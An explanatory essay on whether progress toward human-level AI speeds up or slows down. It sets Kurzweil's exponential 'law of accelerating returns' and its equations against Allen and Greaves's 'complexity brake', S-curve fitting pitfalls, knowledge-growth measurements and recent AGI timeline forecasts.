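# Does Progress Toward Human-Level AI Speed Up or Slow Down? Exponential Trends and the Complexity Brake

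## The dispute and the growth curves it uses

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend on how fast forecasters expect the field to advance, given its rate of progress so far. Some expect progress to speed up because each advance supplies tools for the next. Others expect it to slow down because the remaining problems require ever more specialised knowledge.

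Whether progress speeds up or slows down can change a forecast by decades. Suppose a field was 1% of the way to its goal ten years ago and is 10% of the way there now. It needs another 100 years if it keeps adding 0.9 percentage points a year, but only ten if its progress keeps growing tenfold every decade.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist at Allen's company Vulcan, published the best-known version of the argument in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* in October 2011. Their essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near", responded to the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence exceeds all human capabilities, would arrive in about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that the brain becomes harder to understand as the science goes deeper. They concluded that even human-level AI would not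 exist by 2045, according to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming", as quoted in *Existential risk from AI*. A week later, Kurzweil (2011) rejected the criticism in *Kurzweil responds* and complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, whose title the essay mocked.

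The two sides were arguing about slightly different dates. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, expected machines to "match the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter of a century, so by about 2030, and to go far beyond it afterwards. The year 2045 refers to the later event. Differing definitions still cause confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses "artificial general intelligence" for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from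 computing power mostly give dates in the 2030s.

Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. One possible reason is that they draw different curves through the data.

### Four growth curves

Forecasters mostly have four curves in mind. In the table, *x* is the level of a technology, *x*₀ its level at the start and *t* the time in years. The last column describes each curve on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100.

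| Curve | Formula | Doubling time | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = x₀ + at | x/a, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before | Bends over and keeps getting flatter |
| Exponential | x = x₀ · e^(kt) | 0.693/k, always the same | Straight line |
| Hyperbolic | x = C/(T − t) | (T − t)/2, half of the time left before date T | Bends upwards and becomes vertical at T |
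| S-curve (logistic) | x = L/(1 + (L/x₀ − 1) · e^(−kt)) | About 0.693/k at first, then longer; no doubling is possible above L/2 | Straight at first, then bends over to a flat line at L |

Here *a* is the amount that a linear process adds each year, *k* is the growth rate and *e* is the constant, about 2.718. *C* sets the scale of the hyperbola, *T* is the date at which it would reach infinity, and *L* is the ceiling of the S-curve.

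*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) shows, for population, that the equations behind three of the formulas differ by a single term. Exponential growth follows from dx/dt = kx, which means the yearly gain is a fixed percentage of the current level, x. Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − x/L) gives the S-curve, whose percentage growth falls as x rises and reaches zero at the ceiling, L. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes percentage growth rise with x instead. Growth then looks exponential while x is small and becomes hyperbolic once x is large, when the equation is close to dx/dt = x²/C.

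So Kurzweil and his critics disagree mainly about whether the level a field has already reached raises, lowers or has no effect on its percentage growth rate. A brake can lower that rate without imposing a ceiling on progress. For example, a field that grows linearly by one unit a year has no ceiling, but its growth rate falls from 100% a year at a level of 1 to 1% a year at a level of 100.

Hyperbolic growth is much faster than the word "accelerating" suggests. If a quantity growing hyperbolically takes a year to double, its next doubling takes six months and the one after that three months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

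In a famous 1960 paper, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people who communicate can join forces against nature, so a larger population grows by a higher percentage. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and as a joke they chose 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as the exact date. That date has now passed, and the world population is about eight billion.

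Yakovenko finds that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 describes population well from 1700 to 2000. Since 2000, population has been below the curve, and Yakovenko now expects it to peak around 2030. Hyperbolic growth has to end at some point in a finite world, but the data from those first three centuries didn't show when it would.

### Why early data cannot separate an exponential from an S-curve

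An S-curve is harder to recognise than a hyperbola because its early part is practically an exponential. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year equals 2^t after t years. An S-curve with the same start and initial growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000 equals 1,000/(1 + 999/2^t).

| Year | Yearly doubling | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
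| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two curves differ by 3%. An S-curve with a ceiling of one million would stand at 32.0 in the same year, so telling whether the ceiling is a thousand, a million or absent requires measuring progress to within 3% or better. Hardly any indicator of scientific or technical progress is that precise. By year 10 the curves differ by a factor of two, which is easy to see, but by then the S-curve has passed its inflection point, the moment of fastest growth, and reached half its ceiling.

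Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why better statistics do not let forecasters find the ceiling from early data. Early on, x/L is close to zero, so the factor (1 − x/L) is close to one. Early data therefore contain much information about the growth rate *k* but almost none about the ceiling *L*. The problem is worse if the process is not exactly logistic, and there is seldom reason to think it is. The paper constructs a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point would not reveal the ceiling.

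People who fit S-curves tend to predict the slowdown too early. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic, the fitted turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. Real forecasts have shown the same bias. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but output kept growing, and later forecasters repeatedly announced that the peak was near. A July 2020 paper estimated that COVID-19 infections worldwide would eventually total about 14 million; fourteen months later the count was at least ten times that. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, attributes the bias to the fitting procedure, which flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow. The review recommends trying several fits and favouring the one with the highest ceiling.

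All of this is weaker evidence for exponential growth than it might seem. Both hypotheses predict a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so such a line cannot count as evidence against a ceiling. Measurements of AI have the same problem. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to results that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reads as exponential. They acknowledge that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

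Knowledge from outside the curve helps to estimate *L*. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, so an epidemiologist has an upper limit on *L* before the first case. For science and technology, the comparable knowledge would be an explanation of why progress gets easier or harder as it goes on, and the serious argument between the two camps is about this explanation.

### Inputs, outputs and understanding

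Writers on progress often fail to distinguish between three quantities that a growth curve can track: inputs, outputs and understanding. Inputs are what a field consumes, such as money, researchers and computation. Outputs are the countable things it produces, such as papers, patents or scores on a performance test. Understanding is the stock of theories that explain why things work as they do. In AI, a company's spending on computer chips is an input, its model's score on a mathematics exam is an output, and an explanation of how the model arrives at its answers would be understanding.

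Kurzweil's favourite evidence, the speed and price of computing, concerns how much computation a given budget buys, which is an input to AI. Allen and Greaves wrote mainly about understanding of the brain. Both could be right, because computation per dollar and understanding of the brain need not grow along the same curve.

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to compare them. The number of scientists, an input, has grown exponentially, and so has the number of papers. To measure knowledge itself, Kang and colleagues took 213 million publications and treated each paper as a belief and each citation as a line of descent from an older belief. Their index measures how far this family tree reduces entropy, which is the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one item in a collection. They take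 the entropy of the citation links without any structure and subtract the entropy that remains once the links form a hierarchy.

From 1920 to 2020 this index rose in nearly a straight line. It also did so within separate disciplines and in a parallel set of 7.6 million American patents. The slope sometimes changed, often around a breakthrough, and Kang and colleagues suspect that people who report an explosion of knowledge are seeing one of these bursts. About 9% of papers account for about 91% of the index. Kang and colleagues take the results as support for the complexity brake, Allen and Greaves's name for the slowdown they expected.

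That reading deserves some caution because Kang and colleagues concede that their index is new, not yet widely accepted, and ignores what the papers say. The index also measures entropy, which is logarithmic, and the logarithm of anything that grows exponentially rises in a straight line. For example, singling out one paper among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 yes-or-no questions, and among two million about 21. A literature that doubles every 15 years would therefore add one question every 15 years, however much or little researchers had understood. Some of the index's linear growth may therefore come from the logarithmic unit.

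Kang and colleagues offer a check that does not use the index. They measured the time from statement to proof for 61 mathematical conjectures proved between 1960 and 2019. They found no significant trend, although the number of mathematicians and papers had grown enormously. The sample is small and leaves out every conjecture that was still open.

Milojević (2015) provides firmer support with a simpler count in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*. She drew samples of 10,000 phrases from the titles of research articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine and counted the different concepts in each. Because the samples are all the same size, publishing more papers on familiar topics cannot raise the count. Over the periods she studied, publication volume in these fields rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the range of concepts grew only by a factor of a few. This measure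 also has limits, since a sample of 10,000 phrases can never contain more than 10,000 concepts, and a wide range of topics is not the same as a deep explanation of any of them.

But her physics data show that the number of papers and the range of concepts don't always change together, and no choice of unit can explain this. During the Second World War, the number of physics papers fell by a factor of five, but the range of concepts did not shrink. In the 1970s, the number of papers stayed flat while the range of concepts grew faster than at any other time in the 117-year record.

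## The case for exponential progress: the law of accelerating returns

Before he wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology is an evolutionary process, and that such processes speed up because they build on their own results. In his reply to Allen and Greaves, Kurzweil pointed out that this essay is the only work of his they cited.

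Kurzweil argues that the methods that come out of one stage of progress help to create the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, and he expects this to raise the growth rate itself. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, but he expects another method to take over. He calls such a method a "paradigm" and the switch to a new one a "paradigm shift".

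Kurzweil finds the same acceleration in the history of life and technology. The first steps in evolution, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. The major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. Around the year 1000, a paradigm shift took a century or two, and he thought that by 2001 it took only a few years.

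### The equations

The essay contains a small mathematical model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that the knowledge gained each year is proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting c₁W for V in the lower equation gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which describes exponential growth and has the solution W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t). Computing power grows at the same rate because it is proportional to knowledge. A doubling time of three years, which Kurzweil found for the period from 1910 to 1950, requires c₁c₂ to be about 0.23 a year.

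W₀, the knowledge at the start, has to be greater than zero, but Kurzweil's version leaves it out. Taken literally, his version describes a world where people know nothing about computers, build none and so never learn anything about them.

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that growth had been faster than exponential. The doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the end of the century. To explain this he added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at a rate g, so N = N₀ · e^(gt). Knowledge now grows with the total amount of computing in use, which is spending multiplied by computing power per dollar:

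dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂N₀ · e^(gt) · W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N₀ · e^(gt), so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Writing k for c₁c₂N₀, the solution is

W = W₀ · e^((k/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

This is a "double exponential", an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. The solution printed in the essay instead has t² in its exponent, so its growth rate rises only linearly. That is probably an algebra mistake, because the formula Kurzweil fitted to his data is a true double exponential. In that formula, computing power per dollar doubles every 4.1 years in 1900, every 2.2 years in 1950, every 1.2 years in 2000 and every eight months in 2050.

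A double exponential is finite at every date, unlike a hyperbola, so the model contains no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil agrees that growth rates stay finite. But in the model, spending follows a fixed schedule whatever computers achieve, although his own premise is that spending responds to success. If spending rose in proportion to computing power, dW/dt would be proportional to W², growth would be hyperbolic, and the model would contain a singularity.

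The most doubtful assumption is dW/dt = c₂V. It means that a given amount of computing adds as much knowledge in 2050 as it did in 1950, so discoveries never get harder. Allen and Greaves deny this. If the yield of each calculation were inversely proportional to the knowledge already gathered, W would cancel out of the simpler model and knowledge would grow only linearly. Kurzweil considers V = c₁W too cautious, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better processor design each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it.

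The model also covers only knowledge of how to build computers, so even a perfect fit to the data would be weak evidence of how fast people learn to build minds.

Kurzweil's formula did not keep fitting the data. It predicts that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, but according to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, his own later data fell short by a factor of about 100. If the growth rate had only held steady at the formula's value for 2000, the figure for 2023 would have been about 10¹⁵.

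### Twenty thousand years of progress in one century

The essay's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He doesn't show the calculation, but he seems to apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade then brings 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40 and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The ten decades add up to 20,460 years. The same method explains his remark that a century of progress would take only 25 years, with 20 years of progress coming from the first decade, 40 from the second and 40 from the first half of the third.

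Closing rates overstate the total, since the rate reaches that level only when the decade is over. If the rate rises continuously, the century brings

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/0.693) · (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

of progress, and the first hundred years' worth takes 30 years instead of 25. The doubling time matters far more than the method of adding. If the rate doubled every 20 years, the whole century would bring only about 900 years of progress.

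In the 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that the entire twentieth century had produced the equivalent of 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and he expected the same amount of progress to take 14 years and then seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if continued. That would be true if each interval were half the one before, because the intervals would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, successive portions of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total grows without limit as the series continues.

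If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, it grows by 7% a year. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that people would then have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992, and argues that this cannot be right.

Kurzweil's partial answer is that earlier doublings took longer than ten years, which leaves more progress for earlier periods. In the 2001 essay, he estimates that the twentieth century's progress was equal to about 25 years at the rate of 2000. The 1990s would still account for seven to ten of those 25 years, even though earlier decades produced antibiotics, nuclear power and the discovery of DNA's structure.

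"Years of progress" can be added up only if progress is something people can count, with the amount achieved in 2000 as the unit. Kurzweil counts paradigm shifts. On that reading, the century will bring 20,000 times as many paradigm shifts as the year 2000 did, all of roughly the same size, but nobody has a list of them to check this against.

Other units give very different totals. If we measure progress by computing power per dollar, and this doubles every year, the century will bring about 2 × 10³⁰ years of progress. Kang and colleagues' index, which rises in a straight line, gives 100 years. The figure of 20,000 years depends at least as much on the choice of unit as on what happens during the century.

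### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve. He counts Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, as the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last one and takes over ten years later. Every decade then looks like the previous decade with all its numbers multiplied by ten. Growth is exponential overall, with small waves where one technology replaces another. Other ceilings and other intervals give other results:

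| Ceilings of successive technologies | Years between takeovers | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 10, 10, 10 | Exponential, tenfold every decade |
| 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 10, 20, 40 | Slowing, with each tenfold rise taking twice as long as the last |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | Linear |
| 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 10, 10, 10 | Levels off at 20 |

A successor arrives every time in all four rows. For growth to be exponential, each successor must also raise the ceiling by about the same multiple, and the delays must not grow.

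Kurzweil gives two reasons why new technologies should keep replacing old ones. Each stage provides better tools for the next, as computer-aided design did for chips. Human ingenuity and changing markets also keep supplying new options, much as mutations do in biology. These are good reasons to think that engineers will look for a replacement and have good tools for finding one. They don't guarantee that a replacement exists, that it will be ready when the old technology stalls, or that it will be ten times better rather than just twice as good.

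Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, believes that successions normally end as in the table's last row. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes small S-curves inside a larger "envelope" S-curve, with steps that get bigger until the middle of the envelope and smaller afterwards. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. Both had an obvious limit, since there are only so many stable elements and only so many places in Italy that need a railway. It is much less clear whether computing or machine intelligence has a limit near its present level.

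Modis also tends to predict ceilings too early. In the same chapter, he expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, then pause until poorer countries had built the necessary infrastructure. More than two thirds of the world's people are now online.

### Is it a law?

Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns describes how fast technology has improved so far and, unlike a physical law, can stop holding.

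Kurzweil replied with an analogy from thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, yet the temperature and pressure of the whole gas follow precise laws. He argued that individual research projects are similarly unpredictable, but that the price and performance of a technology follow smooth, predictable curves.

The analogy with gases explains how a trend can be smooth even though every project behind it is a gamble, but not why the trend should be exponential. Individual infections are also unpredictable, but their total in an epidemic follows an S-curve. Physicists can derive the gas laws from the mechanics of an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently, whereas chip companies watch each other and plan ahead. Kurzweil quotes an IBM scientist, Randy Isaac, who suggested that Moore's law might be just a set of industry expectations and goals. Averaging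 over thousands of projects may make progress within one paradigm predictable, but computing had moved to a new paradigm only four times, which is too few to average over in the same way.

Critics also suspect that Kurzweil chose examples that fit his argument. His essay shows exponential growth in computer speed, memory, DNA sequencing, communications and the number of Internet hosts. Aaronson (2008) replied in *The Singularity Is Far* that progress in many other areas, such as transport and energy, seemed to have slowed. In aviation, for example, the speed record for crewed jets dates from 1976, and the supersonic airliner Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor.

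Kurzweil's essay applies the law to all technology but adds that information technologies allow the most precise measurements. He could answer the objection about Concorde by limiting the law to information technologies, but then it would no longer support his prediction of 20,000 years of progress in general.

Selection bias also weakens the argument that a successor will arrive when a technology is exhausted. Suppose the chance of a successor arriving in time is only one in two. About one field in 16 would then get four successors in a row by luck. Anyone who looks only at fields with long exponential records will find the lucky ones and may conclude that successors always arrive. A fair test would require choosing the technologies first and looking at their growth afterwards.

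### Milestones chosen in hindsight

Kurzweil's 2005 book opens with charts of great events from the Big Bang to the Internet, in which the events get closer together towards the present. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complained that the data came from two of his own articles and that Kurzweil had wrongly presented them as 15 independent sources. One of the 15 lists had reached Modis without dates, so he had added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was the average of 13 of the others.

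Six years later, Modis raised a more basic problem with both his own work and Kurzweil's, which is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

Forgetting alone could produce the apparent acceleration. If important events happen at a constant rate, but an event's chance of making the list is inversely proportional to its age, the list will contain as many events from between 10 and 100 years ago as from between 100 and 1,000 years ago. Progress will seem to accelerate towards the present, whatever year the list is written. The last five milestones on Modis's list, which lie 539, 223, 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000, fit this fairly well.

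Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, has since defended the method. He argues that people remember the greatest events, and that his curves depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any event that important. This is plausible for the printing press, but recent events are harder to judge, as the outcome of his forecasts shows.

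Modis had fitted two curves to his 28 milestones. The exponential predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next one in 2033. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reported that none of the five had appeared and counted this as evidence against a singularity. A year later he declared AI a milestone, dated it to 2023 and predicted the next one for around 2050. Neither curve had forecast this well, since 2023 is 14 years after the exponential's first date and ten years before the S-curve's. Counting the smartphone and gene editing as milestones too would make the exponential look more accurate. Because the results depend so much on one person's choice of milestones, they are weak evidence for either side.

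### The forecasts of 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his dates mainly on hardware. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his 2045 date for the singularity as an extrapolation of computing power combined with a guess about how much of it would transform society. Kurzweil also predicted that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he keeps to this timetable, expecting AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and the singularity to occur by 2045.

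Other forecasters now give dates close to 2029, but for different events. In the table, the forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comes from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The forecast by Shane Legg, who founded the company with him, comes from The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Hassabis's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a dissenting forecast come from Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026).

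| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | The singularity: people connect their brains to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold | 2045 |
| Hassabis | AGI: all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 50% chance by 2028 |
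| Legg | Full AGI: the entire range of human cognition, including new scientific theories | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Marcus | AGI as Hassabis defines it | Not this decade |

Legg's minimal AGI comes closest to human-level AI. Hassabis uses a much more demanding standard. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he proposes to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. His AGI resembles Legg's full AGI, yet he expects it several years earlier than Legg, his co-founder, does.

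Legg has changed his mind less than Hassabis. He already expected AGI around 2028 when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023 in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, in September 2026 he was still comfortable with 50% and thought it premature to claim, as some executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had, that AGI had arrived.

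Hassabis, by contrast, spoke of five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026 and two to three years in October. Better AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are part of the reason. Tom's Guide notes that he has also admitted using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes a similar swing in opinion across the field, which began when coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025. He thinks the evidence behind it is impressive but less decisive than it looks.

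Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better than many other predictions. Aaronson, for example, guessed in 2008 that it would take many more centuries or even millennia. If AI does reach that level by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date even though the price of computing fell far more slowly than he expected. Companies have made up part of the difference by spending more. Wiblin puts their capital spending on AI in 2026 at about $600 billion. This fits Kurzweil's premise that success attracts resources, but spending cannot keep growing faster than the economy forever.

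## The case for slowing progress: the complexity brake

Allen and Greaves doubt that faster computers will be enough. In the excerpts reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they point out that Kurzweil's extrapolations get much of their exponential shape from the assumption that ever more powerful computers will keep arriving. A singularity would also need much smarter software, and running today's programs faster would not provide it. Their argument, which AI Impacts has broken down into premises, runs roughly as follows:

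1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as powerful hardware.
2. Programmers could get that software from a detailed scientific understanding of cognition, by copying a human brain, or by building an AI from scratch.
3. Each of these routes depends on scientific discoveries, which do not arrive on schedule.
4. Each deeper level of a natural system takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theory to describe than the level before. This is the complexity brake.
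5. So none of the routes will lead to human-level AI by 2045.

The conclusion follows only if all three routes fail. If each had an independent 20% chance of success by 2045, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Allen and Greaves avoid this problem by arguing that the routes share an obstacle, because copying a brain or building an AI from scratch also requires a deep understanding of cognition. If engineers can build an AI without that understanding, slow progress in brain science need not delay them.

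They had little faith in existing AI research either. According to Big Think, they called its systems "narrow, rigid, and brittle" and expected the brake to slow work on AI as well as on the brain.

### Irregular progress, rising costs and fragmented theory

The complexity brake combines three claims: breakthroughs come irregularly, each step takes more effort than the last, and theory splits into specialized fields. These claims have different consequences for forecasts, though readers often treat them as one.

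Allen and Greaves write that science progresses irregularly, with flashes of insight interrupting long stretches of slow laboratory work, and that major breakthroughs don't come when people predict them. They name neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research as examples. Sometimes a new theory also forces scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled.

Progress can be irregular without slowing down. Suppose a field makes breakthroughs after gaps of 3, 17, 1, 14 and 5 years. Nobody could have predicted the dates, but the average gap is eight years and the gaps are not getting longer. If the gaps are instead 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, progress follows a regular pattern but slows down, because each breakthrough takes twice as long as the one before.

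Random breakthroughs can even produce exponential growth. Suppose they come at an average rate of one a decade and each doubles what a field can do. Over 50 years, five breakthroughs would multiply its abilities by 32. There is about a 75% chance that the actual number will be between three and seven, which would multiply them by between 8 and 128. This makes the amount of growth hard to predict, but gives no reason to expect it to slow.

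Irregularity does make dates uncertain in both directions. If human-level AI had still needed five such breakthroughs in 2011, the expected wait would have been 50 years, but the chance of making all five by 2045 would have been about one in four.

Allen and Greaves say that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find between its neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more. This growing difficulty is the part of their argument that would slow progress. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they add that learning more makes scientists realise how much more there is to learn.

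But finding out that there is more to learn is different from learning more slowly. Suppose neuroscientists know 1,000 facts and believe there are 10,000 in total. While learning another 1,000, they discover that the total is really 100,000. Their knowledge has doubled, although their estimate of the share they know has dropped from 10% to 2%. They should now expect to finish later, but the discovery is not evidence that each new fact takes more work.

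Three months before the essay, the neurobiologist David Linden objected in Boing Boing (2011) to Kurzweil's timetable. According to Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, Linden thought that understanding of the brain grows linearly. Linear growth is enough to contradict an exponential forecast, even if the amount learned each year doesn't fall. Whether each step also takes more work than the last depends on the number of neuroscientists. If their number stays the same, so does the work per step, but if it doubles while progress stays linear, each step takes twice as much work.

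Others have extended the claim about costs beyond the brain. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, applies it to cancer and macroeconomics, and suggests that some fields progress a lot before the brake slows them. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applies it to intelligence itself and expects a mind twice as intelligent to be more than twice as hard to create.

A good theory can also make later steps easier. One reader of Kling's post said that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both were right, because Newton's laws let astronomers calculate the orbits of planets and comets with the same few equations and also raised questions that took physicists centuries to answer. Allen and Greaves mention new paradigms only as a source of disruption, but a paradigm that replaces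 many special rules with one general rule counteracts the complexity brake.

A third reader preferred to call it a "coordination" brake, because many modern problems require people to complete a long chain of steps before they get any benefit. In such fields, practical results can stay at zero for decades while research advances steadily, so an observer would wrongly think progress had slowed and later see a sudden leap.

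The remaining claim is that theory becomes fragmented, and some philosophers and scientists think brain science will always be this way. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta holds that the brain's complexity is an "insurmountable obstacle" to a single general theory of how it produces cognition. The review *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* asks why complexity alone should rule out such a theory, since every scientific theory leaves things out. According to an article at the Genetic Literacy Project, computational theories may yet explain all brains, or researchers may have to accept that brains have no overall logic and settle for an adequate explanation of each small part.

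Fragmentation into specialisms slows progress when people need to combine what specialists find. Ten specialisms form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the work of connecting them can grow much faster than the number of specialisms. Fragmentation may do little harm when the findings are useful separately, because specialists can then work in parallel. For example, an engineer can borrow one learning mechanism from the brain without waiting for a theory that unites all of neuroscience.

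### The brain, the chip and the genome

Allen and Greaves think the brake affects brain science so strongly because brains are built very differently from chips. A computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, controlled by a processor with only a few kinds of parts. In the brain, they write, evolution and the environment have refined each structure and circuit individually. If so, understanding one circuit would help little in understanding the next. Allen told *Forbes* that engineering a brain was like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet plane.

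Kurzweil replied that it is "simply impossible" for every circuit to be unique by design, because the design would require hundreds of trillions of bytes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, or 4.6 bytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so a list of where each one leads would take up about 460 trillion bytes.

The human genome has about three billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the whole genome takes fewer than 800 million bytes. It is therefore more than half a million times too small to contain the list. Much of the genome is also repetitive, and Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, estimated that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

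He explains the gap by repetition. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times. The cortex has about a billion copies of a more complicated module, which he believes recognises patterns, and he thinks the connections between modules are highly repetitive too. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* warns against treating the cerebellum as a guide to the complexity of the cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the cortex.

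PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, had attacked the argument from the genome in 2010, when Kurzweil made an earlier version of it. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers argues that the genome only starts development and that countless interactions then add information, so the amount of information in the genome does not limit the complexity of the result. He compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple. Myers accepts that the cortex repeats similar elements, but says that each neuron is unique, that the differences matter, and that the genome does not specify them.

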